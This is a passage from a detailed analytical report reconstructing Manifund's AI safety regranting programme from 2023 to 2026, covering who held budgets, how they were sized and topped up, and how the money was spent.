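Recruiting from past recipients can also keep the money among people who already know each other. Hobbhahn did research at MATS and then cofounded Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Two Anthropic regrantors, Tristan Hume and Hubinger, funded both MATS and Apollo, and Hume cited Hobbhahn's career as a reason for giving MATS $150,000. Manifund then gave budgets to Hobbhahn and to Kidd, who runs MATS. Each decision makes sense on its own, because MATS has trained many of the field's researchers, but together they work against the wide coverage that Manifund says it wants. Past recipients are easy to assess because Manifund has already seen their work, but organisers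 who rely on them should keep some budgets for people from elsewhere.

### Criticism and Manifund's replies

A commenter on the 2023 launch post argued that regranting is good for exploring only if the regrantors know different people. The commenter saw nobody from Africa or Latin America, few people from Asia, and too few women and people with humanities backgrounds. Manifund agreed that the group was too centred on the United States and the Bay Area, and asked for suggestions. Chen added that he would love to find Republicans or people without a college education.

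One regrantor replied that they did live in Latin America, but that this had almost no effect on what they funded. They thought a group needed people who knew of different opportunities and took different approaches, and that differences in nationality alone didn't ensure this. About a week later, Manifund admitted Araujo, partly for his contacts in places the other regrantors didn't cover, which met both concerns to some extent.

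Another commenter asked for a regrantor who worked on cooperation between AI systems, and admitted that this would make it easier to argue for funding the commenter's own project. Chen invited them to suggest names. As this request shows, outsiders care who gets a budget because each new regrantor is more sympathetic to proposals from their own part of the field.

The 2025 criteria drew no comments in their first months on the EA Forum. A critic on LessWrong later called some of the choices "very questionable" and complained that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive. The argument was mainly about Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of D's choices in 2023, and Besiroglu, who had since joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work. Manifund agreed that regrantors were less active than it would like, but defended both choices. It said it was less pessimistic about AI than the critic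 but open to many views, and asked people to judge regrantors "by their grants rather than their vibe". It thought Aschenbrenner's grant was pretty good, and said Besiroglu had not made one yet.

The critic remained unconvinced, and reasonably so. Manifund has to choose regrantors before it can see their grants for that year, so it needs some other basis for trusting them, and the critic was questioning that basis. The critic also proposed eight people who, in the critic's view, understood the risks better. One of them, Ngo, was already in the 2025 cohort.

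### What Manifund has not disclosed

Manifund has not published the number of applications, any scores, or the names of the people it turned down. It has a good reason to keep the names private, but not to withhold the totals. For 2025, it has not said which regrantors applied, which it invited and which a donor nominated. It's unclear who makes the final decision.

Manifund has not said which choices it regrets. In 2026 it wrote that it was happy with all its past regrantors, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb", apparently as a joke. O'Gara, Thiergart and Besiroglu are missing from that year's wish list, but Hobbhahn, who made ten grants, is missing too, so an omission may not indicate regret.

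## The regrantors of 2023 and 2024

Seventeen people seem to have held a Manifund budget at some point in 2023. Six seem to have received new money in 2024, and five of them had been regrantors the year before. Manifund named nearly all of the 2023 regrantors in its newsletters and its review of the year. It doesn't seem to have published a launch post for 2024, so part of that year's list is inferred from account records and individual grants.

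### The 2023 cohort

| Regrantor | Work in 2023 | Group | Chosen by | Joined or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Large | D | At launch, July |
| Tristan Hume | Interpretability researcher, Anthropic | Large | D | At launch |
| Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR AI | Large | D | At launch |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Large | D | At launch |
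| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, OpenAI | Large | D | At launch |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Ran a crypto trading fund | Small | Manifund | At launch |
| Gavriel Kleinwaks | Project manager, 1Day Sooner (biosecurity) | Small | Manifund | At launch |
| Austin Chen | Cofounder, Manifold and Manifund | Small | Manifund | At launch |
| Rachel Weinberg | Programmer, Manifund | Small | Manifund | At launch |
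| Isaak Freeman | Mathematics student, Berkeley | Small | Manifund | Probably at launch |
| Ted Suzman | ARC Evals, later renamed METR | Small (inferred) | Manifund | Probably at launch |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Writer on AI | Small (inferred) | Manifund | Probably at launch |
| Qualy the Lightbulb | Pseudonymous | Small | Manifund | At launch; left by early August |
| Renan Araujo | Rethink Priorities | Small | Manifund, from applications | Mid-July |
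| Joel Becker | Organiser and forecaster | Small | Manifund, from applications | Mid-July |
| Ryan Kidd | Co-director, MATS | Small | Manifund, from applications | By early August |
| Nuño Sempere | Researcher and forecaster | Small | Manifund, from applications | Date unclear |

All of these names except Qualy's are at the top of an undated list of people on Manifund's website. The list must be from after 2023, because Aschenbrenner appears on it as an investor at Situational Awareness, the firm he set up after leaving OpenAI.

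The five large regrantors were certainly Hubinger, Gleave, Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Hume. Manifund described grants by the first three in the part of its 2023 review about large regrantors, and mentioned a "Dan" there, who can only be Hendrycks. It didn't explicitly put Hume in the same group, but he gave $150,000 to MATS, three times a small regrantor's budget. The undated list also begins with these five.

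The small group's membership is slightly less certain. Manifund discussed grants by most of the group, but Suzman and Mowshowitz are in the table only because they appear as regrantors on the undated list. With them and without Qualy, the group has eleven members, the same number as in Manifund's review.

Qualy withdrew from the programme within about a month for personal reasons. Weinberg wrote in the comments under Manifund's launch post that she had at first told Chen she didn't want a budget, because she wasn't qualified to be a grantmaker. Chen thought Weinberg might pass part of what remained to another regrantor.

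### Twelve, fourteen or sixteen regrantors

Manifund published at least two versions of its launch post, announcing "a cohort of 14 regrantors" in one and "~12" in another. In its year-end review, it counted sixteen, five large and eleven small.

The counts differ mostly because some regrantors joined after the launch. Austin Chen (2023), in *what we're funding (week 1)*, announced Araujo and Becker on 15 July, a week after the programme opened, and Kidd followed within a few weeks. Removing these three from the table's seventeen people gives the launch count of fourteen, while removing only Qualy gives the year-end review's count of sixteen.

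According to the review, Manifund approved Sempere, like the other three, through applications it opened after launching with its first cohort. If so, the table has only thirteen people at launch. Manifund may have already accepted Sempere when it wrote the launch post, or a fourteenth person may have dropped out without appearing in its later posts.

Alternatively, Manifund may have included Qualy among the eleven small regrantors, since it mentioned in the same passage that some had withdrawn. In that case, either Suzman or Mowshowitz probably doesn't belong in the 2023 cohort. The "~12" matters less because it was approximate and may have come from a draft written before everyone had agreed to take part.

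### Kidd and Nanda in 2024

Kidd's 2024 budget is the best documented. His Manifund profile page, *Ryan Kidd*, lists the money going in and out of his account. Manifund deposited $50,000 in 2023 and $250,000 in 2024. His first five grants totaled exactly $50,000, the amount of the 2023 deposit, so his later grants came from new money.

Kidd confirmed the increase when he gave $39,000 to an online AI safety textbook in 2024, explaining that he had "5x the grant budget I had last year". He had adjusted his standards to match, and thought the textbook probably exceeded his 2023 standard for a $7,800 grant.

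Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, was a new regrantor in 2024. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* lists a $250,000 deposit for 2024 and none for 2023. His first grant was $4,000 for open-source sparse autoencoders, tools for picking out the concepts a model uses internally. Longterm Wiki's *Pilot for new benchmark by Epoch AI* lists this project among other Manifund grants and dates it to May 2024, so Nanda had probably joined by about then.

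Nanda's next grants also funded technical research. They included $55,000 for an independent researcher to improve sparse autoencoders and about $16,000 for four MATS participants' computing costs. Late in the year he gave Gavin Leech the $8,000 he needed to start a new survey of AI safety research. Manifund hasn't said whether it or a donor chose Nanda.

Some of the transactions on these account pages are not regrants. Donations to MATS, including the $150,000 from Hume, pass through Kidd's account but were never part of his budget. In the second half of 2024, Manifund credited Kidd and Nanda with $600 each. Nanda gave $500 of his to nine projects, mostly $50 at a time, in what looks like a separate giving scheme.

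### Signs that four of D's choices stayed

Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that all of the large regrantors' money had gone to projects, after Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave used up their remaining budgets in the last two weeks. Grants they made well into 2024 therefore almost certainly came from new budgets.

A grant from the first weeks of 2024 is poor evidence that the person who recommended it was a regrantor in the 2024 cycle. Manifund dates Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for the WMDP benchmark to January 2024, for example, but he had probably recommended it during the December rush. Manifund was then still planning its next round, which it hoped to launch in April.

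Hendrycks's $250,000 grant to AI Frontiers, his organisation's writing platform, is much better evidence. The platform was a couple of weeks old when he defended the grant in 2025. The grant is missing from Manifund's index for the 2025 cycle, and the 2023 money had run out long before, which leaves the 2024 cycle as the source. Manifund deposited the same amount for Kidd and for Nanda, so Hendrycks may have spent his whole budget on this grant.

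Aschenbrenner spent his entire 2023 budget on projects that Ethan Perez was mentoring. He later directed $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new benchmark. He praised FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024, in his explanation of the grant. Manifund was quoting that explanation on its website in March 2025, before the 2025 cycle began. His 2024 budget must therefore have been at least $200,000.

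Hubinger evidently had a second budget, though its size isn't known. According to Manifund, he and Becker gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, between September 2023 and August 2024. Becker's account shows five grants to ChinaTalk totaling $17,550, the last made by early 2024. The August grant must therefore have come from Hubinger, who had used up his first budget eight months earlier.

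Gleave is the least certain case of the four. On the March 2025 version of its regranting page, Manifund quoted him praising Timaeus for assembling a strong team and producing substantial research. Timaeus had only just started in late 2023, so he can't have judged it on those grounds until well into 2024. Manifund presented the quotation as an example of a regrantor's reasoning, so it probably came from a grant, but the page didn't include an amount. Gleave has since stopped regranting, and he now asks people on his Manifund profile not to email him about applications.

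Hume seems to be the only one of D's five regrantors who didn't continue. His known grants, including those to MATS and Apollo, are from 2023, and Manifund described him in 2026 as "an early regrantor".

### Becker and the rest of the small group

Manifund wrote in 2026 that Becker had been a regrantor "every year of the program", but his account doesn't support this for 2024. Manifund's *Joel Becker* lists a $50,000 deposit in 2023 and no new budget until 2025. Two small donations from other people brought his first-cycle budget to $52,500. He had used all of it, on grants and one transfer to Araujo, by around the start of 2024, and he made no more grants until the summer of 2025.

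Becker may have kept the title of regrantor in 2024, or helped others find grants without having a budget of his own. But Manifund more likely overlooked the gap, since it was describing him in one line of a long list.

It is less clear whether the other small regrantors received new budgets in 2025. Chen was making grants in April of that year and Abramovitch in May, although neither was among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025. They could have been spending money from 2024, or new budgets that weren't part of the announcement.

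Manifund lists two grants of $50 from Sempere and one of $100 from Freeman in the spring and early summer of 2025. Grants this small are even weaker evidence that Manifund had given either man another budget, because both probably had a little money left in their accounts.

| Regrantor | Evidence for 2024 | 2024 budget | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | Deposit and his own comment | $250,000 | Stayed (documented) |
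| Neel Nanda | First deposit and first grants | $250,000 | Joined (documented) |
| Dan Hendrycks | $250,000 to AI Frontiers | At least $250,000 | Stayed (inferred) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 to Epoch AI | At least $200,000 | Stayed (inferred) |
| Evan Hubinger | August 2024 grant to ChinaTalk | Unknown | Stayed (inferred) |
| Adam Gleave | Later comments on Timaeus | Unknown | Stayed (inferred, less certain) |
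| Marcus Abramovitch, Austin Chen | Grants in spring 2025 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Joel Becker | No budget deposit, money already spent | Apparently none | Paused, returned in 2025 |
| Tristan Hume | No known grant after 2023 | Unknown | Probably left |
| Araujo, Freeman, Kleinwaks, Mowshowitz, Sempere, Suzman, Weinberg | No known grant from new money | Unknown | Probably left or inactive |

### Why there was probably only one newcomer

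Manifund's totals make it unlikely that other people joined in 2024, made a few grants and left. Manifund counts 22 regrantors on its dashboard over the life of the programme, and 14 of them have grants in the 2025 index, which leaves eight who made grants only in earlier cycles.

Eight people from the 2023 table are known to have made grants but don't appear in the 2025 index: Hubinger, Hume, Gleave, Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner, Araujo, Weinberg and Kleinwaks. If the 22 are the people who have made at least one grant, these eight fill all the remaining places, so nobody else can have joined, made grants and left before 2025.

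The same count implies that Suzman, Mowshowitz and Qualy never made a grant. That would fit Manifund's remark in its 2023 review that some of the small regrantors "weren't active or decided to withdraw".

The weak point is that Kleinwaks no longer appears among the regrantors on Manifund's website, although she recommended $41,700 for a biosecurity project in 2023. If the dashboard also omits her, there is room for one more person, who could be Suzman, Mowshowitz or someone unknown. An unknown person is less likely because Nanda is the only regrantor on the undated list who wasn't in the 2023 cohort.

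### How many people shared the 2024 money

Six budgets of $250,000 would use up all of the $1.5 million that Manifund planned to distribute in 2024. This could be a coincidence, because the full budget is known only for Kidd and Nanda, but the sizes of Hendrycks's and Aschenbrenner's grants are consistent with budgets of $250,000.

The machine-generated wiki lists thirteen regrantors for 2024 but doesn't cite a source that supports the number. Manifund says it had thirteen regrantors in 2025, so the figure may be for the wrong year. Thirteen is still possible for 2024, because Manifund could have given small budgets to several people from the 2023 group, and some of them may not have spent anything.

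If the 2024 cohort numbered about six, it was very different from the 2023 one. Of the small regrantors Manifund had picked in 2023, only Kidd, who ran an established training programme, is known to have received more money in 2024. The others who received money that year were Nanda and, apparently, four of the five people D had picked.

Most of the same people were kept as regrantors in 2024, which makes it somewhat more likely that at least part of that year's money came from D. D had liked the first year's grants and so would have had good reason to keep them. Another donor might have kept them too, since they were well known and had already used the system.

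## The regrantors of 2025

On 22 April 2025, Manifund announced ten regrantors for the year, according to its newsletter, *The Fox Says*. Only two of the ten, Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, had been regrantors before. By January 2026, Manifund had added four people to its list and dropped one, Aidan O'Gara, bringing the total to thirteen.

### The ten people announced in April

In the announcement, Manifund gave only each person's name and organisation. Most of the roles in this table come from the regrantors' own profiles on Manifund's website.

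| Regrantor | Organisation in April 2025 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Research team leader |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force, which works on securing AI systems against state-backed hackers | Director |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley | Not stated |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview | Grantmaker |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research, a research consultancy | Cofounder |
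| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | Chief executive |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario | Researcher |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | Cofounder |
| Richard Ngo | Independent | AI safety and governance researcher |
| Joel Becker | METR | Technical staff |

Manifund called these its "first 10 regrantors" and invited more people to apply.

### From ten names to thirteen

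A copy of Manifund's regranting page from January 2026 lists nine of the original ten and four others:

- Ethan Perez, who led Anthropic's adversarial robustness team, which works on making AI models resist deliberate attacks
- Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a crypto fund
- Ryan Kidd, chief executive of MATS
- Alexandra Bates, a programme manager at Constellation

The four probably joined at different times. Abramovitch's first grant of the cycle was in May 2025, and Manifund deposited $100,000 for Kidd around the end of that month. Bates made her first grant in January 2026 and Perez in February, so they may have joined much later. No newsletter headline between late April and mid-September announces a new regrantor.

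O'Gara, whom Manifund had invited as an exception to its preference against professional grantmakers, is missing from the January list. He could have left at any time after the announcement. He made no grants, but that alone doesn't explain his absence, because Thiergart and Besiroglu made none either and Manifund kept them on the list. Manifund has not said why he is missing or whether he ever received a budget.

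In its 2026 appeal, Manifund wrote that its "pool of 13 regrantors gave away $2m" in 2025, presumably meaning the thirteen people on the January list. The claim is slightly misleading, because two of them gave nothing and some of the $2 million came from people who weren't on the list.

### Returning regrantors and unlisted ones

Four of the thirteen had held budgets before. Becker, Kidd and Abramovitch started in 2023 and Nanda in 2024. The other nine were new, whereas in 2024 most of the known budgets belonged to people D had originally chosen.

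None of D's five choices is on the 2025 list, though at least one of them was active until shortly before the announcement. According to Richardson, Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, in about February 2025. The grant also makes it very likely that Gleave had a budget for 2024, since the large regrantors had used up their 2023 money.

Some of the new regrantors already had ties to the old ones. Abramovitch joined Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume in funding Apollo in 2023, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. In 2025 he and Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, were both regrantors.

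Austin Chen was one of the most active grantmakers of the cycle, though he was not on the list. Manifund attributes 30 of the 146 grants to him, more than to anyone except Kidd. They total about $92,000, and none was for more than $10,000. Chen sometimes both approved a project for Manifund and helped to fund it, as he had in 2023. When he gave $10,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, he wrote that he was "excited to approve this project" and to add some funding himself.

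Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman were the only other people who made grants in the cycle without being on the list, and they gave $200 in total.

### Job changes

Mangla was at Constellation in April 2025, but when she gave $50,000 to Lightcone that December, she wrote that she worked at the AI Futures Project. She is now the project's chief operating officer, according to her Manifund profile.

Two others had changed jobs by the time Manifund published its list of desired regrantors for 2026. Becker had gone from METR to Anthropic, and Abramovitch had become a statistician at Mechanize. They may have moved after the cycle ended in June 2026. The profiles don't help date the moves, because Becker's profile still listed METR as his employer in November 2026.

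All three joined an organisation that already had a regrantor. Mangla joined Larsen's, Becker joined Perez's, and Abramovitch joined the start-up that Besiroglu had cofounded. Manifund had wanted regrantors from many organisations but ended up with less variety than the original list of jobs suggests. It could hardly have prevented this, but organisers who choose people partly for where they work can expect to lose some of that variety within a year or two.

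### Individual budgets

In April 2025 Manifund promised each regrantor "$100k+". The table gives the budgets shown on the January 2026 copy of its page and any later figures that differ.

| Regrantor | Budget in January 2026 | Later figure | Date and basis of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $350,000 | None | |
| Joel Becker | $200,000 | $350,000 | About April 2026, from deposits |
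| Gavin Leech | $150,000 | At least about $167,000 | May 2026, inferred from grants |
| Richard Ngo | $125,000 | None | |
| Ethan Perez | $125,000 | None | |
| Alexandra Bates | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20 March 2026, from a copy of Manifund's page |
| Ryan Kidd | $100,000 | $175,000 | About May 2026, from deposits |
| Marcus Abramovitch | $100,000 | None | |
| Tamay Besiroglu | $100,000 | None | |
| Marius Hobbhahn | $100,000 | None | |
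| Thomas Larsen | $100,000 | None | |
| Lauren Mangla | $100,000 | None | |
| Lisa Thiergart | $100,000 | None | |

The January figures add up to $1.75 million and include increases Manifund had already made to several of the starting budgets. Manifund gave Nanda $250,000 by about April 2025 and another $100,000 in July or August. It gave Becker $100,000 at first and then two top-ups of $50,000 in the autumn. For both, the deposits add up exactly to the January figures, which is a good reason to trust the copy.

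Leech also seems to have started with $100,000. In June 2025 his Manifund profile, *Gavin Leech*, showed $85,000 left after he had made or promised $15,000 in grants. In August he gave $97,000 to a film about people gradually losing control of society to AI, so he must have received more money by then. By the following May his grants came to about $167,000, more than the $150,000 on Manifund's page. Either Manifund had topped up his budget again or someone else had added to it.

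Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, in June 2025 and $15,000 to another project in October. If he started with $100,000 like most of the others, he got his extra $25,000 between those two grants. Perez already had $125,000 in January, before he had made any grants, so his extra $25,000 can't have been a response to his grants.

The evidence for Bates's increase is weaker than for Becker's or Kidd's. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program* stores part of Manifund's page as it was on 20 March 2026, with $125,000 directly before her name, where the other regrantors' budgets also appear. An automated check six days later, Longterm Wiki's *Manifund — Total Funding Raised* (2026), also found three budgets of $125,000, but it probably used the same copy, and its total is lower than the sum of the budgets it lists. The increase is still plausible, because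 Bates had given away about $100,000 by the end of February and would have needed more money to continue.

### From $1.75 million to $2.1 million

In July 2026, Manifund's dashboard showed a total budget of $2.1 million for the 2025 cycle, $350,000 more than the January figures. Increases after January account for most of the difference.

| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen budgets in January 2026 | $1,750,000 | $1,750,000 |
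| Bates, by March | $25,000 | $1,775,000 |
| Becker, about April | $150,000 | $1,925,000 |
| Kidd, about April and May | $75,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Leech, by May (inferred) | At least about $17,000 | About $2,017,000 |

The dashboard's figure is rounded, so the actual total could be between $2.05 million and $2.15 million. That leaves about $30,000 to $130,000 unexplained. A budget of roughly $100,000 for Chen would fit that range, and he gave away nearly that much, but there is no direct evidence that he had one. Other regrantors may also have received top-ups in the spring of 2026.

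Manifund also deposited about $27,000 in Nanda's account around the turn of the year, in two payments, one of them for $2,017. His budget was still $350,000 on the March copy of the page, so Manifund apparently didn't count this money as part of it. The dashboard may or may not include it.

This reconstruction assumes the top-ups were new money. If Manifund instead moved unused budgets from some regrantors to others, the table counts some of the money twice. Manifund hasn't published a breakdown that would show which happened.

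### Why so little of the budget seems unspent

According to the dashboard, regrantors had granted $2.0 million of the $2.1 million, which would leave about $100,000. But Thiergart and Besiroglu alone had $200,000 between them in January and made no grants.

This is partly because some of the grants in the 2025 index came from 2024 money. Kidd made eight grants worth $69,100 in April and May 2025, before Manifund deposited his new budget. Nanda still had about $133,000 from 2024 when the new cycle began. During the cycle he gave away roughly $70,000 more than Manifund deposited for him, so at least that much came from the old balance.

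At least about $139,000 of the $2.0 million came from the two men's 2024 budgets, so the dashboard's total for the cycle includes more than the 2025 money regrantors used. A donor who wants to know what happened to a 2025 gift would need the unspent balances from before and after the cycle, which the dashboard doesn't show.

### The $2.25 million raised

Manifund had raised $2.25 million by the time of the April announcement, $500,000 more than the total of the budgets it listed the following January. In a draft of the announcement, Manifund described the whole sum as money "to distribute to these regrantors", but it evidently didn't hand it all out at the start. If Nanda began with $250,000 and the other nine with $100,000 each, the first ten budgets would have come to $1.15 million, leaving $1.1 million for new regrantors and top-ups.

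By July 2026 the gap between money raised and budgets had shrunk to about $150,000. The 5% contribution to running costs, together with rounding, could explain all of it. But $2.25 million was what Manifund had raised "so far" in April 2025, when it was still looking for donors, and it has not published a final figure for the year. If more money came in after the announcement, the gap is larger and the 5% contribution would not be enough to explain it.

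## Setting budgets and getting them spent

In 2023 Manifund promised regrantors more money than it had and planned to end the programme after six months. This ended in a rush of recommendations that the pool couldn't cover. In 2025 Manifund started by giving out about half of what it had raised and released more over the following year. It avoided another such rush, though several regrantors still left a lot of money unspent.

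| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budgets | About $400,000 each for five people and $50,000 each for eleven | $250,000 for Nanda, about $100,000 for the others |
| Total promised at the start | $2.55 million | About $1.15 million, to the first ten people |
| Money raised | $1.8 million | $2.25 million |
| Promised as a share of money raised | 142% | 51% |
| Deadline | Six months, or when the money ran out | No strict deadline; some balances carried over |
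| People with known increases | Two | At least five |

### Promising more than the pool

The large regrantors had maximum budgets totaling $2 million and $1.4 million to fund them, so together they could spend 70% of that total before the money ran out. The small regrantors had maximum budgets totaling $550,000 and $400,000 to fund them, so they could spend 73%.

Promising more money than Manifund had can work if some regrantors stay inactive, as Manifund expected. If it had promised only what it had, each large regrantor would have received $280,000 and each small one about $36,000. Active regrantors would have run out while money given to inactive ones sat unused. The higher maximums let active regrantors use that money.

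The risk of running short is greater in a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that each regrantor is independently equally likely to spend the whole budget or none of it. The $1.4 million covers three budgets of $400,000, so it runs out if four or five of the five large regrantors spend, a chance of 6 in 32, or 19%. The $400,000 covers eight budgets of $50,000, so it runs out only if at least nine of the eleven small regrantors spend, a chance of about 3%. Manifund overpromised by a similar proportion in both groups, but on these assumptions the group of five was nearly six times as likely to run short.

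Real regrantors can spend part of a budget, and they don't decide independently. A shared deadline gives everyone with money left a reason to spend it at the same time, which makes a shortage more likely than calculated and gives the organiser little warning.

By early August 2023, Manifund had also widened the gap by raising Evan Hubinger's and Marcus Abramovitch's budgets by $50,000 each in recognition of their early grants. There is no sign that it added to the pools. Abramovitch did need the money, since he had already used $40,000 of his first $50,000, according to Manifund's *Marcus Abramovitch*. He had wanted to give the independent researcher Joseph Bloom $50,000, but gave $25,000 because that was half his budget.

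### A slow start and a rush in December

Manifund gave the first regrantors their budgets a few weeks before the public launch in July 2023. In the comments on the launch post, someone warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money. Chen replied that this was one of his top concerns, since grants were already coming more slowly than he had expected. He hoped publicity would bring in more applications.

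A week after launch, Manifund had committed about $70,000 in six large grants. It guessed that the total wasn't higher because regrantors were busy, explanations took a long time to write, and some people were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for somebody else to pay.

The pace then picked up. Manifund had committed $670,000 by about late summer and roughly $0.8 million by around September. The latter was about 42% of its initial $1.9 million, with perhaps 40% of the six months gone, so overall spending seemed on schedule. But some regrantors had barely used their budgets, including Adam Gleave, who had granted only $10,530 of his $400,000.

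In the last couple of weeks of the year, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended more in grants than the remaining money could cover. Manifund had to refuse two applicants and apologised to them for possibly having raised their hopes.

Manifund disliked the rush even apart from the refusals. It thought the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in late December, so regrantors could probably have made the same grants earlier or found slightly better ones. It concluded that future budgets shouldn't reward regrantors for waiting until the last week to spend them.

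A deadline can affect even an active regrantor. For his last grant of 2023, Abramovitch put his remaining $16,650 into a study of how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism. He explained on Manifund that he hadn't known how to spread his budget over the few months or whether he would get any more. He chose the project over a few others on its merits, so the deadline probably affected the size of the grant more than the choice of project.

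Manifund wrote in its review that Gleave and the other two "made use of their remaining budgets", but Manifund's *Adam Gleave* lists only two grants from his first budget, totaling $35,530. Manifund took back the other $364,470 in about April 2024. It probably meant that the three had used up the shared pool. Gleave's late contribution seems to have been $25,000 for research on sparse autoencoders. He may also have recommended one of the grants Manifund refused, which wouldn't appear in his Manifund account.

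The maximum budgets of the five large regrantors added up to $600,000 more than their pool. Gleave, one of the five, spent less than a tenth of his budget, and the unspent money covered about 60% of the gap. Manifund still ran short and had to refuse two grants. If Gleave had spent his full budget, it would have had to refuse far more.

The balance regrantors could see on the site included money that somebody else might spend first. An organiser who wants to overpromise should make this clear to regrantors and ask them to reserve money before telling an applicant to expect it. Closing reservations a month before the deadline would also leave time to raise more money.

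### Busy experts and $400,000 budgets

Manifund reported how many grants each group had initiated and supported in 2023. The average in the last row of the table assumes both groups spent their whole pool.

| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 11 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Grants supported per person | 3 | 3.7 |
| Average amount per supported grant | About $93,000 | About $9,800 |

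The six large-group grants that Hubinger didn't make match the known grants of his four colleagues. Gleave and Hume made two each, and Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner made one each. Aschenbrenner paid his grant to Ethan Perez's projects in two parts, $200,000 at first and another $200,000 two months later, after he saw their progress and learned that they still needed money.

Manifund is probably partly right that $400,000 is too little to hold a busy expert's attention. A researcher who can influence a whole AI company's work may reasonably see a $10,000 grant as a distraction, and one large grant to a trusted colleague takes much less time than twenty small ones.

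But budget size can't be the main reason. Hubinger also worked at Anthropic and had roughly the same budget as the others, yet he made more grants than the other four combined. In 2025 Neel Nanda made 22 grants from a budget of slightly under $400,000 while leading a research team at Google DeepMind. People differ in how much they enjoy this work and how often their jobs bring them opportunities, and a larger budget wouldn't necessarily have changed either for the less active experts.

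A $50,000 budget seems large enough for a few months of a researcher's salary or one small project, but too small to start an organisation without help from other funders. Becker thought that people didn't suggest new organisations to him in 2023 because these would need more than he could spare from a $50,000 budget. Gavriel Kleinwaks chose a $41,700 biosecurity project partly because she could fund all of it herself.

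### 2024: similar budgets and unspent balances

Manifund seems to have mostly dropped the two budget sizes in 2024. Ryan Kidd and Nanda had $250,000 budgets, and Manifund deposited $225,000 for Gleave, a cut of almost half. The deposit confirms that Gleave was a regrantor that year.

In 2024 Manifund gave Abramovitch no new money and took back the last $1,051 in his account, although it had doubled his budget the year before as a reward. It made its next deposit in 2025.

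The three regrantors whose budgets are known spent them at different rates. Before the 2025 cycle began, Nanda had granted about $117,000, or 47% of his budget, and Kidd about $168,000, or 67%. Gleave had granted about $102,000 by late 2024, and his $100,000 grant to SaferAI in February 2025 brought him to about 90% of his budget.

This time Manifund let Nanda and Kidd keep their unspent money, about $83,000 in Kidd's case. Carrying money over removes the reason for a last-minute rush, but it also makes decisions easier to put off, and donors may wait longer for their gifts to have any effect.

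The 2024 total is only a rough figure, found by subtracting the 2023 and 2025 cycles from the $5.1 million on Manifund's dashboard. The 2023 pools held $1.8 million, but in its review Manifund counted about $1.92 million in grants that year, excluding gifts from unaffiliated donors. The following totals allow for this difference and for rounding.

| Cycle | Money granted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.8 million to $1.92 million | Pools and Manifund's year-end count |
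| 2024 | About $1.15 million to $1.37 million | Subtraction |
| 2025 | $1.98 million | Sum of the listed grants |

The estimate for 2024 assumes that Manifund counts regrants on the dashboard the same way as in its 2023 review. Known grants provide a partial check. Those by Gleave, Kidd and Nanda, plus Hendrycks's $250,000 and Aschenbrenner's $200,000, total about $940,000, which leaves roughly $200,000 to $430,000 for Hubinger and anyone else who had money that year.

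### Top-ups in 2025

In comments on Richardson's review of past regrants, Chen explained that Manifund wanted more regrantors with smaller budgets for 2025. Manifund could then give more money to those who used their budgets well. It says top-ups go to regrantors who are "making exciting grants".

Becker received the most increases. He had granted $72,000 of his first $100,000 when Manifund gave him the first of two autumn top-ups, and by the end of January he had spent everything. Around April 2026 he received two more deposits, of $100,000 and $50,000. He then granted $99,980 and $50,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney.

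The matching amounts suggest that Manifund knew what Becker wanted to fund before it gave him the money. If so, this top-up was more like a grant application than an independent budget. A second opinion is useful when one person is committing as much as $150,000 to a young organisation, but it gives Manifund more influence over grants than the word "regranting" implies.

Kidd and Abramovitch were also running low when they got more money around May 2026. Kidd had roughly $11,000 left when Manifund added the first of two top-ups totaling $75,000. Abramovitch received $25,000 when he had about $8,000 left, most of which he apparently intended for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

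Manifund gave Nanda another $100,000 in July or August 2025, although he still had about $216,000, some of it from 2024. He didn't need the new money for at least six months. He granted only about $45,000 over the rest of the year, then gave $200,000 to Forethought in February 2026. Manifund may have added the money because it trusted his judgment, or because it knew he was considering a large grant.

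Abramovitch's increase also helps explain the $2.1 million total budget that Manifund's dashboard shows for 2025. The previously known budgets and increases add up to about $2.02 million. Adding his $25,000 and the $27,000 that Manifund deposited for Nanda around the turn of the year gives $2.07 million, which rounds to $2.1 million. Chen may therefore not have had a separate budget, but it is unclear where he got the money for his grants.

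Unlike a deadline, which rewards waiting, top-ups give regrantors a reason to spend early. Their weakness is that an organiser can see how fast someone spends long before anyone knows whether the grants were good. Becker was also more doubtful than Manifund that regrantors with larger budgets find proportionally more opportunities. He expected one person's grants to get worse fairly quickly as the budget grew, because each regrantor hears about a limited number of projects. If he is right, an organiser should sometimes recruit another regrantor instead of giving more to an active one.

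### Who spent the 2025 money

The table adds up all 146 grants in a copy of Manifund's dashboard from 6 July 2026. The amounts for Nanda, Becker, Kidd and Abramovitch come from the exact figures in their accounts, and the rest come from the dashboard's rounded entries.

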